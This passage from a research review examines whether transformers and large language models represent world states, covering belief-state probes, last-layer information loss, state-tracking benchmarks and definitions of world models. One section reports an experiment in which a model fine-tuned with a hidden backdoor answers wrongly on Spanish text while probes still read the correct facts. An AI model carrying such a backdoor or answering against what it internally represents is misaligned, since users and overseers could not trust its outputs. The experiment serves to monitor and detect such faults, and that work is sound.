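They then measured how far apart the regression placed pairs of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) but poorly matched those between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the transformer's activations separated many states that a next-token predictor could have treated alike.

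This result depended on using all the layers together in the regression. When Shai and colleagues used only the last layer, the regression fitted the belief states poorly, and no other single layer was good enough either. Using several layers gives the regression more inputs, which by itself would improve the fit somewhat. But the extra inputs are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the fit also got better during training, as the network's predictions improved, while the number of activations stayed the same.

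Their better-known result, for a process called Mess3, is less relevant here because different belief states in Mess3 also give different next-token predictions. A transformer therefore needs to distinguish them to predict the next token anyway. Mess3 has three hidden states, each of which tends to emit its own token, and its belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in the last layer of a transformer trained on Mess3. It remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and it disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

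A transformer doesn't have to store beliefs in a form that a linear regression can read. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand to solve Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Trained transformers do represent them linearly, but this is a finding about training and doesn't follow from the theory of prediction.

### What the last layer drops

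Dividing the training signal this way helps explain why the last layer loses these distinctions. No later layer can attend to the last layer's output vector, so the pre-cached part of its signal is exactly zero. If a distinction is irrelevant to the next token, the direct part doesn't support it either, which leaves only sharing to support it. Consistent with this, Rofin and colleagues found that the gap between how well probes read useful and useless discs grew with depth.

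In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the training objective mathematically. In an idealized model where training can place each context's vector anywhere, contexts that can be followed by the same set of tokens end up at the same point in part of the space. The researchers confirmed the effect on artificial data and small sets of real text.

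A model can gradually lose distinctions that the next token does not need. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages in which each input has one correct output. In the simplest language, an input might consist of an identification number, "dark red" and "small circle", with "red circle" as the output. Early in training, last-layer vectors for inputs that shared a colour or a shape were similar even if their outputs differed. After thousands of passes over the data, the vectors in the larger models depended mostly on the output. Dark red and light red circles had nearly the same vector, and red circles were no closer to red squares than to blue stars. Earlier layers could still show the similarity between inputs that shared a colour or a shape.

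These models predicted only one token per input, so no later prediction could have used the lost information. They also saw the same examples thousands of times, unlike most language models. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what training eventually does to the last layer than of how much information an ordinary language model has lost when its training stops.

Whether a test finds that a model distinguishes two states can depend on which layer is tested. Two states that allow the same next tokens may look identical in the last layer and clearly different a few layers earlier. If fine-tuning relies mainly on what the last layer contains, this may be one reason fine-tuned models tend to give such states the same label.

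Even the choice of point within a layer matters. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked inside a transformer with a single layer, trained on Mess3. The correct way to update a belief is step by step, with each new token changing the result of all the earlier ones. Attention instead adds up separate contributions from the tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues show that the activations after attention closely follow

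$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left(P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the hidden states before any token is seen, and $P(S_d \mid z_s)$ gives their probabilities at the current position $d$ if token $z_s$ were the only one known. The result is also a fractal, but a different one from the true belief states. The MLP then converts it into the correct pattern. A researcher who read the activations between the two steps might conclude that the transformer had the wrong beliefs, when it had only half finished calculating them.

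In Conditioned Majority, the mark showing that a token came after "A" stays at that token's own position until the network uses it, so a probe that read only the most recent position could miss it. A search for a distinction should therefore cover all layers and earlier positions too.

### Beliefs with several parts

The belief states in these experiments are small enough to fit in the residual stream. A vector with a separate probability for every possible board in a game such as Othello would be far too long. As Shai and colleagues point out, a transformer would have to compress it, and the compression might merge some states.

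Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied one way to compress beliefs, which is to store what is known about each part of the world separately. They combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need $5 \times 2 = 10$. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations fell to about ten, although the model had more dimensions available.

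Separate beliefs about the parts of a world lose information when the parts depend on each other. For example, one belief state might be that two hidden switches are either both on or both off, with equal probability, and another that exactly one of them is on, with either equally likely. Each switch has a 50% chance of being on in both states, so a network that stored only the two separate probabilities would merge them. In experiments where the five processes depended on each other, the transformers still began with separate beliefs, even though this made their predictions worse, and added the missing dimensions only later in training. A model that hasn't finished training may therefore miss the distinctions that depend on how the parts of a world are related.

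Othello avoids this problem in principle. The moves determine the board, so there is no uncertainty left, and a list of the 64 squares describes the board completely. At two dimensions per square, that list takes 128 dimensions, and Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512.

Recurrent networks develop belief states too. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that activations were arranged in largely the same way in transformers and recurrent networks. The training data came from several processes, including some that no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can describe.

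Little of this later work tests whether networks keep distinctions that the next token doesn't need. Piotrowski and colleagues used Mess3, where different beliefs give different next-token predictions, and the same is true of the beliefs about each part in the 2026 study of factored representations. The evidence that networks keep distinctions the next token doesn't need still depends heavily on Random-Random-XOR.

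### Are the beliefs used?

Regression shows only that the activations contain the beliefs, not that the network uses them. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that the original study of Mess3 never edited the directions it found. Mess3 is well suited to testing such edits, because one can calculate the exact prediction that should follow from any belief and compare it with the network's output after the edit. The paper's main claim is that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to pick out features that fail this test.

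*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests OLMo-2-1B, a general-purpose language model, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A probe could read the ideal observer's belief from the model's activations with a high $R^2$. But interventions didn't have the expected effect on its predictions, even when they replaced the entire residual-stream vector, so the model evidently based its predictions on something else. The paper also shows that how much a belief state helps prediction depends on the process. If the latest token almost reveals the hidden state, a rule that uses only that token predicts nearly as well as a full belief state.

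*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for such claims. If a researcher divides a network's activations into states, the division should predict how the states follow each other in new sequences, and editing the activations from one state to another should change the network's predictions accordingly. The researcher should also compare the results with those from an untrained transformer.

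### Training for more than the next token

Training may not find a distinction even when predicting the next token requires it, as the star-graph task shows. Each input describes several paths that lead away from a central point, names the end of one path as the goal, and then gives the route to it. Only the first step is hard, because after that there is only one way to go. Networks trained on the next token quickly learn to follow a path once they are on it, but they choose the first step at random, so with five paths they reach the goal 20% of the time. Hu and colleagues prove that once a network has learned this shortcut, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, which is notoriously difficult for gradient-based training.

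Their Belief State Transformer has a second network that reads the end of the sequence backwards. Given the beginning and the end of a sequence, the model must predict both the token that follows the beginning and the token that comes just before the end. This forces the vector for the beginning to contain everything relevant to the future, because the probability of any continuation can be built up from its last token:

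$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t}) = \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} P(x_j \mid x_{1:t},\, x_{j+1:T}).$$

A perfectly trained model can calculate every factor on the right from the vector for the beginning and the vector for the part after $x_j$. If two beginnings had the same vector, the model would predict the same future for both.

The Belief State Transformer solved all the star graphs that Hu and colleagues tried, including those with five paths. Small networks trained to read its first vector could predict every later token on the route, while the vector from an ordinary transformer contained only part of that information. Its main drawback is slow training. On a set of children's stories, the original version trained at about a fifteenth of the speed of an ordinary transformer and predicted the next token worse. An improved version predicted the next token as well as the ordinary transformer but trained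 at about a quarter of its speed.

Next-latent prediction takes less compute. Teoh and colleagues use a small additional network to predict the transformer's next final vector. The transformer could make this too easy by producing the same vector at every position, so they treat the target as fixed when they calculate the gradient. In effect, the last layer gets a training signal from later positions, which it lacks in ordinary training. When the small network predicts only one step ahead, training is about as fast as usual.

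Some evidence suggests that the last layer then keeps more information. Teoh and colleagues trained several models on children's stories and fitted linear probes to their final vectors to predict tokens up to 20 positions ahead. Probes on the next-latent model were the most accurate at long distances, and that model predicted the next token as well as the ordinary model did. Models trained to predict several tokens directly did worse on the next token, and the advantage of their probes faded quickly with distance.

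In a harder test, a model must keep track of five objects while a series of permutations rearranges them, with 60 possible arrangements. Teoh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on series of 12 permutations. Next-latent training improved accuracy within that length, but neither it nor ordinary training enabled the transformer to handle longer series. The small additional network, however, was more than 95% accurate on series of 36 when it started from the transformer's first vector and then ran on its own. Its vector must therefore distinguish the arrangements well enough for the network to update them correctly many times in a row.

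The results on Manhattan taxi routes are less informative about whether the model keeps states distinct. Next-latent training raised the compression score only slightly, and the five reported measures don't include the distinction test. One of the five, the effective number of dimensions in the final vectors, fell from 160 to 53. Teoh and colleagues take this drop as a sign of a more compact world model, but a model that merged different intersections could also use fewer dimensions.

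The gains also do not clearly carry over to general text. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent training made next-token predictions slightly worse. The average score on standard benchmarks was 58.8% without it and between 58.8% and 59.2% with it.

Random-Random-XOR would be a more direct test of these methods. A transformer trained in the ordinary way loses the distinctions between many of the 36 belief states in its last layer. If next-latent or belief-state training works as the theory predicts, the final vectors should separate all 36, including those with the same next-token prediction.

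## Do large general-purpose models keep states apart in what they say?

Large general-purpose models are harder to test than Othello models. A researcher can compute the true board after any list of Othello moves, but nobody has a list of possible states for most of the emails, contracts and computer programs that general-purpose models read. Many wordings can also describe the same state, so a model may fail a test because of the wording even if it can follow the situation. These models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends partly on reasoning that can change from one run to the next.

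Researchers usually get around the first problem by describing a small artificial world in words. With commercial models, they also can't see the activations, and often can't see token probabilities. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) proposes a chess-based test that needs no probes, so it works for models of any design.

### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues (2024) used puzzles about three people and three seats. Each statement gives someone's seat or the distance between two people. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one of those arrangements. For example, "A is in seat 1" leaves two arrangements, ABC and ACB. Adding "B is next to C" rules out neither, so the state stays the same. "B is in seat 2" would then be valid, but "B is in seat 1" would not.

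The researchers let each model reason in writing before it answered whether a further statement was possible. For the compression test, they gave the model two sets of statements that lead to the same state and asked about the same five further statements after each set. The pair failed if the model accepted any of the five after one set and rejected it after the other. For distinction recall, they sampled five statements that are valid in one state and invalid in another, and checked whether the model's answers distinguished the two states.

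| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

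GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements left only one arrangement, but it contradicted itself on 79% of the compression pairs. (The paper's text says that no model scored above 0.40 on compression, and an appendix says none scored above 0.35, but the table gives 0.53 for the larger Qwen model. Without that model the highest score is 0.35, so the text may be older than the table.)

GPT-4 could score 0.21 even if most of its answers were right, because each pair had five chances to fail. If it answered 84% of the individual questions correctly and its errors were independent, it would pass about 21% of pairs. Some of the contradictions may also have been random, since the model wrote new reasoning for every question. Asking the same question several times after the same statements would show how many were random.

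Answering by coin flip would score about 0.03 on compression and 0.25 on distinction recall, so GPT-4 was clearly using the statements. It may have handled a single known arrangement well but several possible arrangements badly, which would explain why it could solve every complete puzzle. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

### Long series of changes

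*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could track people in a line as they changed places. The models were generally more accurate than a baseline that ignored the changes, though some failed after many changes. Adding people to the line did not lower accuracy, though the researchers had expected it to. This may be because a model can sometimes get the right answer from the initial order alone.

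The most recent results come from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduces the StateBench test. Each of its four kinds of problem sets starting values for several variables and applies between 8 and 64,000 updates, and the model must give the final values. The last column of the table gives the median share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final state.

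| Kind of problem | What the updates do | Steps that could affect the final state |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Repeat the variable's initial value | 8% |
| Overwriting | Set a variable to a new fixed value | 8% |
| Adding | Add to a variable's current value, or overwrite it | 76% |
| Swapping | Exchange the values of two variables, or overwrite one | 75% |

The study tested four recent commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the constant and overwriting problems. Their accuracy on the adding and swapping problems fell as the problems got longer, and reached chance level at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

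When a variable is overwritten, a model can find its final value in the last update that mentions it. When variables swap values, the model has to follow values from one variable to another, and a single mistake can make the final state wrong. A problem of 25,000 tokens has roughly 1,000 updates. If a model got 99.9% of them right and every mistake carried through to the end, it would reach the correct final state only 37% of the time. So current models lose track of long series of dependent changes, but this doesn't show that they confuse two states after a short text.

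Part of the difficulty is that transformers have a fixed number of layers. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this prevents them from tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects through sequences of every length in a single pass. Writing out intermediate results relaxes this limit, because each step can start from the last written result.

StateBench also presents every problem in six wordings, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions, and people moving between rooms. Wording strongly affected the smaller open models. Some solved nearly all the constant problems when the text described "magic numbers" but were close to chance when it described spreadsheet cells, although the updates were the same. A failure in one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can't track the state at all. The two 7-billion-parameter models scored about 90% on overwriting,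 but no open model did better than chance on swapping at any length, even in its best wording.

### Reading states from general-purpose models

Before Othello-GPT existed, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) read world states from BART and T5, two general-purpose models pretrained on ordinary text, in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. In one of the two worlds they tested, a text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions, such as draining 2 units from the third. To find a beaker's final contents, they averaged the activations at the eight tokens that first describe it. A probe compared this average with the model's encodings of candidate sentences, such as "the third beaker has 2 blue", and chose the best match.

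They also applied the probe to one token at a time. It was correct up to 74% of the time on tokens from the beaker's own description, but at most 45% on tokens from the next beaker's. Much of the information about the final contents was therefore where the text introduces the beaker, before the instructions. This is possible because BART and T5, unlike most current models, encode text in both directions.

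*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that large general-purpose models did worse when tested on their predictions. It concluded that the models either don't capture the world state or don't use it. Giving a model access to the state during training improved both its tracking and its writing.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how a transformer might compute the state. They fine-tuned Pythia and GPT-2 models to output the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Working through the rearrangements one at a time would take about one layer for each. Some of the models instead seemed to combine neighbouring stretches. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at position $t$, the activation there after layer $\ell$ represents

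$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^{\ell}+1} \cdots a_t,$$

the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements. Seven layers are then enough for 100 of them. Other models first worked out whether the final order was an even or an odd number of swaps away from the initial one, and filled in the rest later. Even the order of the training examples could decide which method a model learned.

Two kinds of evidence support this account. First, the length of the sequences after which probes could read the state grew exponentially with layer depth. Second, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for part of the sequence at one layer. The stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer also grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the model uses the combining method.

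A probe in a middle layer could therefore miss a distinction the model makes by its last layer. For example, with three objects, a model of the second type separates the three even orders from the three odd ones before it separates the orders within each group. But Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models on the correct state at every step and leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

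Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, got a different result with ordinary language. Their texts list the objects in seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with an unfinished sentence about one box. They trained some probes on CodeLlama-13B to find which box holds each object, and others to tell only whether an object is in the box named in the last sentence. For objects mentioned in the text, the first kind was less than 30% accurate (chance is about 12%) and the second was close to 90% accurate (chance is about 50%). Probes at earlier points in the text also failed to find an updated state.

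Othello-GPT, by contrast, encodes nearly the whole board after each move. This could be because many squares can affect the next Othello move, whereas the unfinished sentence makes only one box relevant. The model in the box task seems to gather the relevant information about that box once the text names it.

### Removing an object from the wrong box

Tang and colleagues also found one way these models merge states. An instruction to remove the jar from Box 2 changes the activation for "jar" so that the model is less likely to name a jar later, whichever box the question is about. In the original test, each object appears in only one box, so this shortcut gives the right answer. The researchers predicted cases where it would fail and wrote 300 texts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

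| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Removes an object from one box while another box holds the same kind | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object and later puts it in a box again | 62% | 1% |

The second case is the clearest. In the first, a reader might suspect that the instruction contains a mistake, but in the second, if Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill, removing the pill from Box 0 should not affect the answer about Box 3. Erasing the mark at a single layer brought the missing object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two cases, so the mark causes many of those failures. Erasing the mark helped less in the third case, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

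The larger model made fewer of these errors, and neither model wrote out any reasoning first. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often current models make them.

### When the internal state and the answer differ

A model may also represent a situation correctly but describe it wrongly. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tested this on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. A probe must find the right words and match them to the right person, because "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" and "Greg is a physicist and Laura is a nurse" contain the same names and jobs but describe different states.

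Earlier work had found that the activation for a name or an attribute is roughly a sum of two parts,

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k).$$

The first part encodes the word, such as "Greg" or "nurse", and the second encodes which person it belongs to. Feng and colleagues erased the difference between the two people's second parts, then searched for changes to the activations that made the model match people and attributes correctly again. They found 50 directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Swapping two people's activations along these directions swapped their attributes in the model's answers, so the model uses this information.

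They fitted the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They then made the model's answers unreliable, either by putting "Always answer the opposite" before the text or by adding a backdoor, a hidden fault created by fine-tuning the model to answer wrongly when the text was in Spanish. The scores below are the number of facts in both the extracted and true sets, divided by the number in either set.

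| Text | Condition | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates | "Answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories | "Answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | "Answer the opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish | Backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A probe that found the right words but matched them to people at random would score about 0.3, so the probes must be detecting who has which attribute. The backdoor result is stronger evidence than the result from instructing the model to give the opposite answer, because a model needs the correct answer to follow that instruction and would be expected to retain it.

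The probes make too many mistakes to replace the model's answers in ordinary use. They got all six facts right for 55% of the stories, compared with 93% for the model's answers. In the backdoor test, the probes got all six right for only 9% of the Spanish texts.

A third test used texts that state people's genders, sometimes against the stereotype for their occupation. Both the answers and the probes were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probes' accuracy fell much less. Some of the bias therefore seems to arise when the model works out who is who, and some only when it answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison and also found the probes more robust, particularly when the text contradicted a stereotype.

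### One changed word in a chess analysis

Written reasoning can also lead a model to different answers from the same state. Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, gave Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B the moves of a chess game and asked them to reason step by step about the best next move. He then replaced single tokens in the reasoning with the model's second-ranked token and let the model continue.

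In one example, the model first wrote that it would analyse the position, then recommended moving a pawn to b5. When "step" replaced "position" in that opening phrase, the model recommended moving a knight to c5. Modenbach collected 4,000 such cases. According to Stockfish, the replacement typically changed the value of the resulting position by about 90 centipawns (0.9 pawns). The collection contains only replacements that changed the advice, so it doesn't show how often replacing a word has this effect.

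The board is the same before and after the replacement, but two good moves may be nearly equal, and a model can recommend either without misreading the board. Different advice therefore doesn't by itself show that the model treats one state as two. In this example, the model also lists the pieces incorrectly before it chooses a move. It puts White's king on d1, although the king has never left e1, and leaves out White's queen.

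But the activations of these models contain a good deal of information about the board. Modenbach trained 737 linear probes, each to detect one kind of piece on one square, using the labels "mine" and "yours". Their median accuracy was 96.6% for Qwen and 88.7% for Mistral, where guessing would give 50%. The test positions came from random games, so accuracy on the example position might be higher or lower. Running the probes while the model writes its list would show whether the error was already in the activations.

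### Must a predicted state match word for word?

Some developers use language models as simulators. A program, called an agent, chooses an action, and the model writes what the agent would observe next. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models predicted the next state with 99% accuracy in ALFWorld and 98% in SciWorld, two text-based environments. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, accuracy stayed in the mid-50s for models given only a few examples in the prompt.

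Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, argue that matching the real text is the wrong goal. If a predicted shop page leaves out the product the agent is about to choose, most of the words are still right, but the agent can't act as it would have. Leaving out several other products changes more words but may not affect the agent's choice. To compare ways of scoring pages, they removed either irrelevant products or the one the agent needed.

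| Score | Irrelevant content removed | Needed product removed |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour score | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Only the behaviour score in this table ranks the useful page higher. It uses a fixed reference model to compare how probable the agent's recorded next action $a$ is after the predicted page $\hat{s}$ and after the real page $s$:

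$$R = -\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a \mid h, \hat{s}) - \bar{\ell}(a \mid h, s)\,\right|.$$

$h$ is the history and $\bar{\ell}$ is the action's average log-probability per token. The best value is 0, which the table converts to 1. A simulated page also loses points if it makes the action more probable than the real page does, because a simulator that makes tasks too easy is misleading.

Huang and colleagues then trained simulators with this score as the reward. To test them, they had agents act in the simulated shop, then replayed the same actions in the real WebShop environment. Among the tasks an agent could solve directly in the real environment, they measured the share that its replayed actions also solved. This share rose from 34.5% to 48.3% with Qwen3-8B as the agent and from 76% to 84% with GPT-4o, but only from 73% to 74% with GPT-5. The simulator's word-for-word accuracy hardly changed (79.05%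 before and 79.19% after), so it would not have shown the improvement. Training on word overlap instead of this score lowered the share for Qwen3-8B to 31%.

This standard allows a simulator to merge states that lead the agent to the same action. As with next-token classes, the risk is that two pages may require the same click now but different clicks later. The reward checks only one recorded action at a time, so it may not penalize a page for omitting a detail that the agent will need several steps later. Which details matter also depends on the agent. Li, Cao and Cheung draw a related distinction between internal representations that help a model predict future states and those that guide actions towards a goal.

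### What researchers have tested at scale

Several findings from small models also hold in models with billions of parameters. Linear probes can identify chess pieces from the activations of general-purpose models, and edits to information about people or boxes change the answers as expected. The Tulu experiments confirm that a model can encode a fact correctly and still answer wrongly.

There is less evidence on merging and splitting errors. The seating puzzles test both, but only in older models. StateBench covers current models, but a wrong final value doesn't show which of the two errors caused it. Nobody seems to have tested whether large models separate states that allow the same next tokens as well as they separate other states. Nor does anyone seem to have edited a general-purpose model's internal representation of a chess board to see whether its advice changes. Fine-tuning on random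 labels and searching for positions that lead to illegal moves also seem limited to small models so far.

The explanation of why training preserves distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next token has had only one test at scale, an indirect one on Gemma 2 2B. In the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, the model encoded belief states but apparently didn't use them. When a commercial model loses track of a long series of swaps, outside researchers can't check whether the correct values are still in its activations.

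## What must be shown before a model is said to represent a state?

Two researchers can accept every result about Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it represents the board, because they use different criteria. At least five are in use:

- The state can be decoded from the activations, and not just because the input gives it away. Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg ask for little more than this.
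- Editing the decoded state changes the predictions to match. Many interpretability researchers and some philosophers require this, because a model may never use what a probe can read.
- The predictions fit the true state over all continuations. Vafa and colleagues used this criterion in 2024, since anyone who wants to recover a map or a set of rules from a model depends on its outputs.
- The state guides what the model learns on new tasks. Vafa and colleagues added this in 2025, on the grounds that a model that has grasped a world's structure should fall back on it when data are scarce.
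- The model can simulate the results of actions. Melanie Mitchell treats this as part of what a world model is.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes behaviour, decoding and editing as three levels of evidence, and counts Othello-GPT as successful at all three. These criteria are more independent than the word "levels" suggests, because meeting a higher one does not guarantee that a model meets those below it.

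### A minimal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give their definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. An observation function $\alpha$ turns the world $W$ into the network's input. The network computes its activations from the input with a function $f_1$, and its output from the activations with a function $f_2$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are two simple functions, $\varphi$ from the world to $M$ and $g$ from the activations to $M$, such that

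$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))) \quad \text{for every } w \in W.$$

In Othello, $w$ is a game in progress, $\alpha$ lists its moves, $\varphi$ gives the board, and $g$ is a probe. For $g$, "simple" usually means linear, while $\varphi$ only has to be something people can describe. The equation only needs to hold approximately.

The definition omits the results of actions by design, and under it, accurate predictions don't prove that a model represents a state. A program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

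To exclude trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none could read it from the output. If linear probes are the standard, the first condition means that no network can have a learned model of the walker's position, because that position is a linear function of the input tokens. The set of occupied squares in Othello is also a linear function of the moves, but the colours of the discs are not.

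The same condition raises doubts about reports that language models encode where places are. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map, so a probe that finds coordinates may be recovering a pattern already in the text. Garg tested a weaker baseline, the spelling of each place's name. For places around the world, spelling alone predicted the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.61, while published probes on two Llama-2 models reached 0.88 and 0.91. For places in New York City, spelling reached 0.33 and the probes 0.22 and 0.36. The New York result is therefore no evidence of a map inside the model. The worldwide probes beat this baseline, but they might not beat one based on word counts.

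A world model in this sense may still have no effect on the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if its value alone determines the output, and they doubt that anyone will find a complete one in a system like ChatGPT. A weaker condition is that the world model determines some aspect of the output. For example, Radford and colleagues (2017) found a neuron that tracked whether the writer of a product review was pleased. Fixing its value made the generated text positive or negative, although the neuron did not determine the next character. A world model can also be local, working only for some inputs, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose models have only local ones.

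### Compressed models that can be run forward

Mitchell's criteria come from a history of systems that did well for the wrong reasons. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photo contained a ruler, because rulers were more common in its training photos of malignant lesions. Another network played the video game Breakout well until researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels. Mitchell contrasts these shortcuts with the mental models that seem central to human understanding. Those models are compressed, capture causes and can be run forward to make predictions.

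She also describes a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas, which ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system can show which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show both. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

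In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board representation is causal and relevant to its task, but finds no proof that it is abstract or efficient to use. She doubts that the model could adapt to new situations, such as a ten-by-ten board. That test would be unfair because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail whatever it had learned. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the model on a few games with a different arrangement of the four starting discs and measure how quickly it adapts.

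Evidence that a model tracks the current state does not show that it simulates what would happen next. *Before the Choice* distinguishes a representation of the current board from representations of the boards that other moves would have produced. Its final experiment tested whether a probe could detect the consequences of options that a language model had not chosen. It used pairs of small artificial worlds that differed in which unchosen option led further. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As with other failed probes, this result is weak evidence that the representation is absent.

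Some evidence suggests that Othello-GPT encodes the rules as well as the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, linear probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and separated three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, outflanking no discs, and playing out of turn. Even without labels, a score based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time. These results are only correlations, and a model's activations can reflect that a move broke the rules even if the model did not compute the move's consequences in advance.

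In one sense, any model that tracks a state can already simulate. For example, a researcher can add a hypothetical move to Othello-GPT's input, read the new board with a probe, and repeat. The model then works like an orrery, with the researcher as the user who chooses the moves and reads the results. Mitchell notes that nobody understands well what fills the user's role when the world model is inside a brain or a machine. Simulation of this kind doesn't show whether Othello-GPT itself computes the results of possible moves before it makes a prediction, and neither do edits to its representation of the current board.

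### Degrees of understanding

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three tiers of understanding instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. A model has conceptual understanding when it has one internal feature for the same thing under different descriptions. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts and, in the dynamic form, updates them as the situation changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorized cases with a compact general method. One example of this third tier is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. It first memorized its training examples, then developed a method that treats numbers as angles on a circle and also works for sums outside those examples.

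Beckmann and Queloz put Othello-GPT in the second tier. They consider a sceptic who compares it to a climate model, where a classifier could find the jet stream in the variables although no variable stands for it, and nobody would say the model understands jet streams. They reply that Othello-GPT's board can be read linearly, that the probe directions are laid out roughly like the board itself, and that editing the model's internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts.

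The argument from layout is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the model uses the layout, and Li and colleagues had found a fainter version of the layout even with probes trained on random projections of the moves. The edits are strong evidence that the model uses the board, but they don't resolve this sceptic's objection, because shifting the jet stream in a climate model would also change its forecast. A better reply may be that the climate model does represent the jet stream. The comparison would then be an objection to calling this understanding, but not to calling it representation.

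The tiers apply to mechanisms rather than to whole models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" in which memorized answers, rough shortcuts and general methods run in parallel. Because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, they argue that good performance alone is a poor reason to trust a model in unfamiliar cases.

### Models that meet one criterion and fail another

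No real network fits any single criterion perfectly, but imaginary ones show how far apart the criteria are.

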